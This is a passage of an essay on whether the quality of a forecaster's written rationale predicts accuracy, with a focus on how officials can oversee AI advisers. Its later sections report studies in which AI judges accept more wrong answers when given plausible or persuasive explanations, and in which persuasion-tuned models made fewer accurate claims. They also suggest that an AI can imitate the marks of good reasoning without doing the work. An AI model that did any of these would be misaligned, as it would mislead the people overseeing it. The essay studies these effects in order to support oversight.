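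Very high returns can even be a warning, as Brown (2026) argues in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*. Brown, formerly head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, writes that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can compound. A standard version of this limit comes from the Kelly formula for sizing bets. For a strategy with an information ratio of 1, no amount of borrowing can raise long-run growth above about 65% a year, and growing that fast means yearly swings of around 100%. A fund with that much skill that made 439% in a year would therefore have been very lucky, and probably took enough risk to lose most of its money.

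Tests on past data have the leakage problem described above. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes how researchers at Tsinghua University tried to avoid it. They removed identifying details from Chinese companies and had several AI models trade the shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the main Chinese index, but another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. With results that far apart, one model could easily have finished well ahead by luck, and an investor would also have needed to choose Qwen in advance.

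The fundamental law shows how long a convincing record has to be. A forecaster with a correlation of $r$ needs about $(2/r)^2$ independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2, which is 1,600 bets if $r$ is 0.05. If 100 companies try and only the most successful one announces its results, a more sensible requirement is a t-statistic of about 3.3, which takes about 4,300 bets. A portfolio with an information ratio of 1 takes four years to reach a t-statistic of 2 and eleven to reach 3.3. If FutureSearch's 25% came from a single year, and luck alone typically moves such a portfolio by 15 points, about one in 21 portfolios chosen without skill would do at least as well.

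The company would also have to record each trade before the outcome, deduct all costs, and include every portfolio it abandoned, just as the fund scorecards include closed funds. Outsiders would need to check that the profit didn't come from a known source of return that investors could have bought cheaply through an index fund.

A ministry can ask a political adviser for the same kind of record, and may not have to wait as long for it. If the adviser's departures from the base rate have a correlation of 0.2 with what happens, about 100 resolved questions would give a t-statistic of 2, provided the questions are independent. Questions about the same election would not meet that condition.

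## Studies comparing written rationales with later outcomes

Lv and Ke found useful signal in analysts' reports but did not assess whether the reports were well argued. To test whether better rationales accompany more accurate forecasts, researchers need many forecasts with written rationales and known outcomes, plus a grade for each rationale. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, took the forecasts, rationales and outcomes from the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament and graded the rationales.

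### Grading 55,463 rationales

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers left 424,764 comments on their forecasts, but about 175,000 of these were one of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, each paired with a probability. Their median length was 35 words.

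The researchers then wrote descriptions of sixty patterns of reasoning, drawn mainly from research on judgment and from the tournament's training materials. One pattern is using past cases to work out a base rate. Another is "confirmation bias", which they define as favouring one outcome and citing evidence for it without looking for evidence for other outcomes. They predicted whether each pattern would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. The language model GPT-4o read each rationale and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).

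The researchers combined each rationale's sixty scores into one using LASSO, a form of regression that gives weight to the patterns that help predict accuracy and sets the other weights to zero. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every rationale had a composite score from a model fitted without its question.

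They measured accuracy against the crowd, because a low Brier score on an easy question is no achievement. The crowd's forecast was the median of the last 11 forecasts that other people had made on the same question:

$$BS_{\text{diff}} = BS_{\text{crowd}} - BS_{\text{forecaster}}$$

Each score is the crowd's squared error minus the volunteer's, so a positive score means the volunteer did better than the crowd. If the crowd says 60% and a volunteer says 80%, the volunteer gets 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. Of all the forecasts, 43% beat the crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

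### Single forecasts and whole forecasters

The composite score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The earlier conversion turns this into a likelihood ratio of a little under 1.5 for a good rationale, or closer to 1.3 if both quantities are normally distributed. Older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words, had a correlation of only .06 on the same forecasts.

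The researchers also averaged each forecaster's pattern scores over a season and found a correlation of .51 with that person's average accuracy. This analysis covered the 1,770 cases in which someone had written rationales for at least ten questions in a season.

The second number is much higher mainly because a single outcome is noisy. Suppose the crowd says 50%, a volunteer says 60%, and 60% is exactly right. The volunteer gains 0.09 if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. Individual results typically vary around that average by about 0.1, ten times the average gain. Nothing in the rationale could predict that variation, so even a perfect measure of reasoning would have a low correlation with the result. Over 100 such forecasts, the noise in the average shrinks to about 0.01, the same size as the gain. Averaging also makes the quality scores less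 noisy, since one hurried comment counts for less.

The two figures therefore apply to different decisions. An official who has a single memo on a single government should use something like .19. An official choosing among several advisers, with a dozen or more memos from each, could justifiably put much more weight on the difference in the average quality of their memos.

Some of the .19 correlation may come from the volunteer's probability rather than the text. The prompt showed GPT-4o the probability next to the rationale, and the pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the two matched. A forecast of 97% is risky however well it is argued, and a grader that sees the probability can take that into account. The researchers tried six variations of the prompt, all of which included the probability. The correlation is therefore best read as the value of a rationale and its probability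 together. An overseer usually has both, but can judge the probability without reading the rationale.

Changing the grader made little difference. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro reached .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters. A more flexible statistical model raised the single-forecast figure to .22.

The results did change when GPT-4o looked for each pattern in a separate request. It then reported clear mistakes in translating the argument into a probability in 473 of 500 rationales, compared with fewer than 1% of the full set when it scored all sixty patterns together. An overseer who asks a model whether a memo contains one particular fault may get a "yes" for almost any memo.

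### Better at finding bad forecasts than good ones

The correlation between rationale quality and accuracy was .19, but accuracy rose unevenly as quality increased. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

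An overseer who discarded the worst-argued third would have removed many poor forecasts. But the average for all forecasts was about −0.045, so the remaining ones must still have been slightly worse than the crowd's median, by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on average. The overseer could have used that median without reading any rationales.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could improve a group forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question, kept the ten or twenty with the best-scoring rationales, and combined those. This hardly improved on the median of all thirty, probably because most of the wild forecasts this method would remove already have little effect on a median. Selecting people by their past accuracy, or by the average quality of their rationales over the season, worked better.

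In comparisons between forecasters, higher scores still went with greater accuracy further up the scale. On a measure where zero is the average participant, accuracy rose by 0.24 across the lowest third, 0.12 across the middle third and 0.08 across the top third.

This lopsidedness has a plausible cause. A rationale can show that the forecaster ignored the deadline, misread the question or considered only one side, and any of these mistakes can ruin a forecast. When a rationale avoids them, the forecast's accuracy still depends on how the forecaster weighed the evidence and on facts the forecaster didn't know, both of which are hard to see in the text. A poor memo would therefore give the ministry reason to distrust the 85%, but a good one would mostly show that the adviser had avoided some common errors.

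### The patterns that went with accuracy

For single forecasts, the features with the largest negative weights were extreme confidence (writing that something "will" or "will not" happen), confirmation bias and speculative language. The feature with the largest positive weight was a match between the rationale and the number, followed by describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible.

That looks like a contradiction, since calling something impossible is about as confident as a forecaster can be. The researchers had made no prediction about this pattern because such language can reflect either justified certainty or overstatement. A volunteer who pointed out that parliament would not sit again before the deadline had good grounds for saying "impossible". The regression weighs the patterns jointly, so it may be separating justified certainty from overstatement.

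When the comparison was made by forecaster, the strongest signs of accuracy were rationales that matched the numerical forecast, attention to how much time was left, and agreement with a teammate's point. The strongest signs of inaccuracy were oversimplifying, rationales that didn't match the numerical forecast, and taking only an "inside view", which means analysing the case without considering how often similar things have happened. Of the patterns that clearly correlated with accuracy, over 90% did so in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that a situation was too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy.

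Causal arguments appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. Causal reasoning had a small negative weight in both regressions, which is some reason for caution about memos that rely mainly on causal arguments.

Earlier researchers had found some of the same signs with simpler tools. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The 500 most accurate wrote longer justifications, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and referred more to the past than the 500 least accurate. A model given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer's task is harder because it also includes the people in the middle. When Zong and colleagues compared the top and bottom thousand, the model's accuracy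 fell to about 65%.

The researchers also tried to identify good forecasters from the first justification each person wrote. Of the 100 people their models ranked highest, 64 to 67 were in the better half of forecasters. When the researchers ranked people by the score of their first forecast, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known, 62 of the top 100 were in the better half.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, a manuscript by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues of work published in 2022, reports that top forecasters more often compared a case with similar past cases and more often addressed arguments that pointed in opposite directions. The manuscript illustrates the first habit with a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019. One volunteer wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another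 noted that the last such launch was in 2017, which at least gives a forecaster a frequency to start from. In the 2026 study, an automatic detector for comparisons with past cases was the best of the older measures, with a correlation of .28 with forecasters' accuracy.

*Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer* (Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that a machine-learning model predicted very well which of 1,530 forecasts would be accurate. But the model used the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings from their peers as well as their written rationales, so its success doesn't show how much the rationales contributed.

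The signs of an accurate forecast can also reverse between settings. Zong and colleagues ran a second test on 16,044 notes in which stock analysts forecast company earnings, and compared each analyst's most and least accurate forecasts. The most accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements, whereas on Good Judgment Open the accurate forecasters made more of them.

Both results could be true if good forecasters are generally more tentative, but any one forecaster tends to be right when they feel sure. Zong and colleagues suggest this, though they had only 19 analysts to check it with. If they are right, an official should count the same hedged sentence in an adviser's favor when comparing several advisers, but against a memo when comparing several memos from one adviser.

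### What human readers rewarded

In the tournament's fourth season, the organisers showed some of the rationales to other forecasters who had already made forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters rated each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the project's training that included comparison with similar cases, attention to key players and openness to other views. The checklist was sensible, and the raters were well informed and probably better prepared than most officials.

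The raters' average rating had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues calculated the composite for the same 5,190 rationales, using weights from the first three seasons, and its correlation was .23. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, who could not see the probability that went with each rationale. They couldn't have noticed, for example, that a cautious argument came with a forecast of 98%.

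Length was one of the main things the raters rewarded. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated .62 with its average rating and −.03 with its accuracy. In the full set of 55,463 rationales, the correlation with accuracy was also about zero. The square root is used because going from 50 words to 100 impresses readers more than going from 450 to 500.

Raters were right about the direction of most patterns. They preferred rationales with facts and concrete detail, and marked down vague or oversimplified ones, whose forecasts did tend to be less accurate. But they weighted these features badly. In a regression that included all the patterns and length, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. Length had the largest effect on the ratings and a slightly negative effect on accuracy.

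Raters also disagreed with one another: when two people rated the same rationales, their scores had an average correlation of .33. Each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging them cancels much of this disagreement. After a standard correction for that averaging, the correlation between a single reader's ratings and forecast accuracy is about .04. At that level, an official reading alone would learn almost nothing about accuracy from an overall impression of quality, and would do better to concentrate on specific checks.

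### The same test on questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so outcomes in that data could have influenced its scores, a risk Lv also faced. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the composite, with its weights unchanged, to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025.

Participants in this experiment forecast numbers instead of probabilities, giving a middle estimate and a range. The researchers ranked participants by accuracy on each question. Other participants rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts. The table gives correlations with accuracy.

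| Rationales | Composite, single forecasts | Human ratings, single forecasts | Composite, forecasters | Human ratings, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, fourth season | .23 | .07 | .50 | .40 |
| 2025 experiment | .16 | .19 | .46 | .33 |

The composite still performed well, so GPT-4o's memory of past events can't explain most of the original result. Human readers did much better than before and slightly outperformed the composite on single forecasts. Their ratings also distinguished average rationales from good ones, which the composite hardly did.

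It isn't clear why readers improved so much. A rationale for a numerical question often includes the latest figure and the recent trend, and a reader may find it easier to judge whether an estimate fits those than whether an argument about a coup is sound. The composite was also at a disadvantage, because its weights came from yes-or-no questions. Readers still tended to rate longer rationales higher (r = .53).

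The 42,809 rationales concern only 24 questions. If careful reading happened to help on a few of them, those few could have raised the human figure considerably. A reasonable range for the correlation between readers' impressions and the accuracy of a single forecast is therefore about .07 to .19. The ministry's political question is more like those that gave the lower figure.

### Rationale or track record

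An overseer who knows how accurate an adviser has been may not need to grade the adviser's memo. Karvetski and colleagues compared how well several predictors from one season of the tournament predicted accuracy in the next, averaging the results over three pairs of seasons.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
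| Composite score of rationales | .16 | .55 |
| Size of forecast revisions (smaller is better) | .13 | .57 |
| Number of words | .03 | .30 |

For single forecasts, the composite was a slightly better guide than past accuracy. Past accuracy is the same for everything a person writes in a season, so it can't show when a good forecaster was careless, though the rationale for that day's forecast might. When results are averaged over a season, careless days matter less and past accuracy is clearly the better guide.

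The .70 correlation probably overstates how stable accuracy is. For this comparison, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. People who answer many questions one year tend to do so the next, which raises the correlation.

At the level of the single forecast, both predictors are weak, and using them together would help only a little. If they carried completely separate information, their combined correlation would be

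$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.21$$

People who forecast well also tend to write better rationales, so the two must overlap in practice. The composite's main advantage is that it needs no history, so an overseer can use it on the first day with a new adviser, when the only alternative is to trust everyone equally.

### Grades for AI rationales

People wrote the rationales in all these studies, mostly in a few sentences and before language models could help them. There is much less evidence about rationales written by AI.

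Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives AI models questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news sources and the same market prices, so differences in their forecasts come from how they use the information. On a sample of the questions, the researchers asked models to set out their reasoning, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded it from 1 to 5 on five points:

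- choice of sources
- extraction of evidence from them
- synthesis of the evidence into an argument
- translation of the argument into a probability
- recognition of uncertainty and counterarguments

The table compares the grades of seven of the models with their Brier scores on the full set of 1,367 events.

| Model | Average grade | Grade for synthesis | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.88 | 4.14 | 0.184 |
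| o3 | 3.81 | 3.93 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 2.32 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.29 | 0.219 |

Models with higher grades generally forecast better. Across all 11 graded models, the correlation between average grade and Brier score is −.87 (lower Brier scores mean smaller errors). The models differed most on synthesis and on translating arguments into probabilities, and Yang and colleagues conclude that these skills now limit forecasting more than finding evidence does.

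But much of that correlation comes from the three weakest models. Without them it falls to about −.6, which could easily be chance with only eight models left. GPT-4o's grade was far below Gemini 2.5 Flash's, yet their Brier scores were almost identical. The market price, which comes with no rationale, scored 0.187 and beat every model in the table except GPT-5. More capable models also tend to do better at almost everything, so they could write better arguments and make better forecasts without one causing the other.

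The bigger limitation for an overseer is that these are averages for whole models, like the .51 for forecasters rather than the .19 for single forecasts. They may help a ministry choose between two advisers, but they don't show whether one adviser's better-argued memos are more accurate than the rest.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, seems fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues had people grade 170 of the rationales without seeing its grades, and the two sets of grades differed by 0.42 points on average. Over 94% of the human grades were within one point of the grader's, but most of the models graded average between 3 and 4, which makes it easy to be that close. Claude Sonnet 4 did not obviously favour its own reasoning, which it ranked eighth out of 11.

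In one of the benchmark's examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same ten sources to forecast a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. The market gave Madrid about a 74% chance of winning. Both models' rationales mentioned Madrid's superior quality, its line-up problems and new tactics, and the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. GPT-4o gave Madrid 70%, on the grounds that Madrid's problems made a draw more likely, while Gemini gave Madrid 79%, on the grounds that Al Hilal's problems outweighed Madrid's. Each rationale is consistent with its forecast, and neither contains a mistake that would help a reader choose between them.

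A study of AI as a stock analyst comes closer to testing individual forecasts. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova, describes how Edward Xuejun Li and three co-authors gave GPT 7,114 company earnings announcements. The model selected key sentences and financial figures, then forecast earnings per share a year ahead. Its forecast error was 16.8% lower when its choice of figures was one standard deviation closer to what human analysts had used.

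This suggests that which figures an AI uses can help predict the accuracy of even a single forecast. But the model's choices matched the analysts' more closely for companies that disclosed more detail and had more analysts following them, and such companies may simply be easier to forecast. The measure is also based on which figures the model used, which an overseer can check, and not on how well it argued from them.

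The model's stated confidence carried some information but was a less dependable guide. It did not systematically fall for periods after the training data ended, when the model should have been less sure. Knowledge of outcomes leaked through the training data may also have inflated the model's accuracy for earlier periods.

Some signs of a good forecast differed between people and AI. GPT did better when it selected forward-looking sentences from an announcement, while the analysts whom Zong and colleagues studied did worse when their own notes dwelt on the present and future. These results don't conflict, because quoting a company's guidance differs from speculating about what comes next. But a checklist built from human rationales needs to be tested on a model's rationales before anyone relies on it there.

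### Good patterns without good forecasts

Human rationales are informative partly because good reasoning takes effort. Someone who writes that four of the last twenty similar governments fell has probably looked up the figure and used it, since people who don't look it up usually leave it out. A language model, however, can add a base rate, a counterargument and a paragraph on timing to any memo in seconds.

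When nearly every memo has these features, quality scores vary less, which statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose the link between quality and accuracy stays exactly as it was for people, but the quality scores of AI memos vary only a fraction $u$ as much. The correlation then becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = .19$ and $u$ at one quarter, the correlation falls to about .05. It would be lower still if a model learned to produce the features without doing the work they used to indicate, because the link itself would weaken.

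None of these studies tested this inference directly. A direct test would involve grading thousands of memos from one AI system and comparing each grade with the accuracy of that memo's forecast. Two findings are consistent with the inference, however.

A forecasting tournament randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29, and scored higher on statistical reasoning, use of facts and recommended forecasting practices. Their accuracy was almost identical to the untrained group's. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and earlier analyses of the tournament did find that training improved accuracy, but the rationales clearly improved more than the forecasts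 did.

Yang and colleagues compared AI models' forecasts under their structured reasoning prompt with forecasts under the ordinary prompt. The structured prompt did not significantly change any model's Brier score. They conclude that it mainly produces an organised summary and doesn't improve the prediction. A developer could therefore make an AI adviser's memos look more thorough without improving its forecasts.

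Karvetski and colleagues had to drop ten of their sixty reasoning patterns because fewer than 1% of the volunteers' rationales in the tournament contained them. These included breaking a question into parts and estimating each one, testing how the answer changes under different assumptions, and discussing how reliable a source is. A nine-page AI memo can easily include all three. They are sensible practices, but the study offers no evidence on whether a memo that contains them is more likely to be right.

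A poor AI memo may still be informative. If a capable model puts the chance of a government falling at 85%, but its memo never mentions how often such governments fall or cites no evidence against a fall, the official has found a fault the model could easily have avoided. The ministry's memo compares the country with others that had similar inflation and covers the electoral calendar, so it would do well on two of the patterns. If all its evidence points towards a fall, it would do badly on confirmation bias, which is among the stronger warning signs in the human data.

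### If hardly anyone can predict the outcome

Some people in the tournament consistently forecast better than others, so success there was not mostly chance. The correlation between good arguments and accurate forecasts may well be lower for political questions three years ahead, because forecasters have less skill at those questions for their rationales to reflect.

It would not necessarily fall to zero, because forecasters can still differ in how much harm they do by being overconfident. Take a field where nobody can know anything beyond the base rate $b$. A forecast of $p$ then has an expected Brier score of

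$$E[BS] = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second depends only on how far the forecast is from the base rate. With a base rate of 30%, a forecast of 35% would score 0.2125 on average and a forecast of 85% would score 0.5125. If people who write overconfidently also give more extreme forecasts, graders could predict accuracy from the text even if no one in the field had any real knowledge.

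That correlation would be useless to the ministry, which can see that 85% is far from 30% without reading the memo. A more useful study would test whether better-argued forecasts are more accurate than others equally far from the base rate. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy against the crowd, which adjusts for question difficulty, but they did not separate the quality of an argument from how extreme its forecast was. Their .19 is therefore a generous estimate of how much the written argument alone would add to a forecast about 2029.

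## Experiments on how readers respond to explanations

Researchers test how a rationale affects readers by changing the explanation while holding the facts or the accuracy constant, then measuring how far readers' beliefs move. Correlations between rationales and accuracy don't show this effect.

### Detail makes a forecast seem likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because relations are suspended in every future where both events happen:

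$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) \le P(\text{suspension})$$

But the forecasters who read about the invasion gave estimates more than three times as high. The table shows this result, from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), along with two others. The figures are geometric means, which suit very small probabilities because a few large answers affect them less than they would an ordinary average.

| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a possible cause |
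|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the experiment, notes an advantage of using separate groups. Someone who sees both statements might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", but the first group never saw the invasion mentioned.

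Using separate groups also has a drawback, because it can't show that any individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. If so, the second group learned something from the scenario, and the first group's estimate was too low. A rationale can inform its reader in the same way. But to be consistent, the second group would also have had to rate a suspension from any cause at least as likely as one that came with an invasion, and the experiment didn't collect that estimate from them.

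Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people tend to answer an easier question, which is how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% of a new group made the error. The causal link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the combination persuasive.

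They also found that a motive or cause raises an event's apparent probability most when it is plausible and the reader would not have thought of it. A well-read AI adviser should be good at finding such causes. The ministry's memo describes a cabinet split, and the official may well start judging how likely the government is to fall if the split worsens. But the ministry asked for the chance of a fall for any reason, which also depends on how likely the split is to worsen.

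### Imagining several futures at once

Tetlock found a related problem when experts imagined scenarios for themselves. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists judged the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada or Japan, then thought through how each might come about. Each future seemed more likely once they had imagined a route to it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures came to add up to more than one. Foxes, the better forecasters in his main study, were more willing than hedgehogs to take each scenario seriously and more prone to this problem.

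Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the official starts with the probabilities in the first column below, reads an equally good memo for each outcome, and ends up with those in the second. All the figures are invented.

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Before reading | After reading | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government stays in power | 60% | 65% | 46% |
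| Government loses an election | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| Coalition collapses | 15% | 30% | 21% |

The chance that the government loses power has risen from 40% to about 54%, even though the memos were equally good, because two of them described losing power and only one described staying in power. An adviser can therefore shift a reader's estimate by describing more of the routes to one outcome, even if every sentence is true and well argued. The Good Judgment Project later taught some of its volunteers to write scenarios while avoiding this error and the common habit of predicting too much change.

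### More material and one-sided material

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a study of what happens when judges read more about a case. The 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read about a real young man in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how confident they were. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right.

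Between the first stage and the last, the judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, so their overconfidence grew from about seven points to 25. In Tversky and Griffin's terms, the extra pages made the case feel stronger without adding weight. The study used only one case, and another might have contained more useful material. The questions were also close to impossible for these judges, but that makes the study more relevant to fields where experts predict little better than chance. A nine-page memo could make an official more confident than a one-page memo would, even if the extra eight pages contain nothing that helps to predict what will happen in 2029.

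In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some participants the arguments for only one party to a legal dispute. Others, called jurors, read the arguments for both parties and said which they favoured. The first group predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both sides.

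These readers knew they had seen only half of the case, but they still didn't correct for it enough. Asking them to compare the strength of the two sides' arguments, including the ones they hadn't read, helped. In Barnett and colleagues' stick game, a third of the participants didn't expect contestants to show their best stick, although the instructions had made each contestant's incentives public. So warning an official that a memo is one-sided is probably not enough. The official needs to work out what the other side's memo would contain, or ask for it.

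### AI explanations and human readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read a language model's answers to exam-style questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tournament's raters also rewarded length that had nothing to do with accuracy.

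The researchers also rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. This made readers' estimates more accurate. Such rewriting works only if the internal confidence is informative, as it was for exam questions. For a question about 2029, the model's confidence could be as unreliable as its forecast.

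Citations can have an effect like that of length. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and attached zero, one or five citations to its answers. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random and so could not have supported the answers. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but people chose whether to check, so those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with.

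The largest experiment on AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

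The experiment shows that people respond strongly to the density of information in a text, and that a text can become less reliable as it becomes denser. It doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, because a model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones. It also can't show whether people ended up further from the truth, because it measured changes in political attitudes, which have no correct answer.

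An official can guard against the worst cases cheaply. If only 62% of a memo's claims are accurate, checking five at random will turn up at least one error about 91% of the time:

$$1 - 0.62^5 \approx 0.91$$

If 95% of the claims are accurate, the same check finds an error only 23% of the time. Passing it would suggest that the memo's facts are mostly sound, but would not show that the 85% figure is.

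### A plausible explanation is enough for AI judges

A ministry might use a second AI to screen the adviser's memos. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models in a similar role. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was right. The images included medical scans, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation.

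Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain explanation they rejected 29.7%, a drop of 12.7 percentage points. The drop was 13.8 points when the explanation was the reasoning the model had generated along with its answer. A justification written afterwards therefore reduced rejections about as much as that reasoning did, though whether an explanation gives a model's real reasons is a separate question.

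Deliberate persuasion did no better, with a drop of 12.5 points. The researchers tried 41 techniques, from threats to packing in information, and had other models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each text contained. Those ratings did not correlate with how much a technique lowered rejections. Screening memos for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: no explanation | Plain explanation | Persuasion | Right answers rejected: no explanation | Plain explanation |
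|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 16.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But explanations swayed Luna on a second set of questions, about where objects are in a picture, so its resistance may not carry over to political memos either. The eight open-source judges were the most vulnerable, with an average drop of about 20 points. All 14 judges are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

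The last two columns of the table matter as much as the first three, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw explanations. Cai and colleagues separated two possible causes with signal detection theory, which describes a judge by two numbers. *Discriminability*, $d'$, is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The *criterion*, $c$, is how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer, with lower values meaning easier acceptance:

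$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the share of wrong or right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the average rates in the table, a plain explanation moves $c$ from about −0.46 to −0.84, but $d'$ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient but could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

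Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.33 in favor of the answer. With plain explanations, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, and the ratio fell to 1.24. Rejections became more informative, as their likelihood ratio against the answer rose from about 1.8 to 2.4. An overseer who uses an AI screener should therefore take its objections to a well-explained memo more seriously than its approval.

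Little of this shows up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. A ministry that tests a screener therefore needs to look at the results for right and wrong answers separately.

The content of the explanation did matter. Generic text made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The explanation had to fit the answer, and an AI adviser's memo nearly always will.

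Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On easy questions that they could answer correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a persuasive one. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied a lot. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's.

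### Hearing both sides

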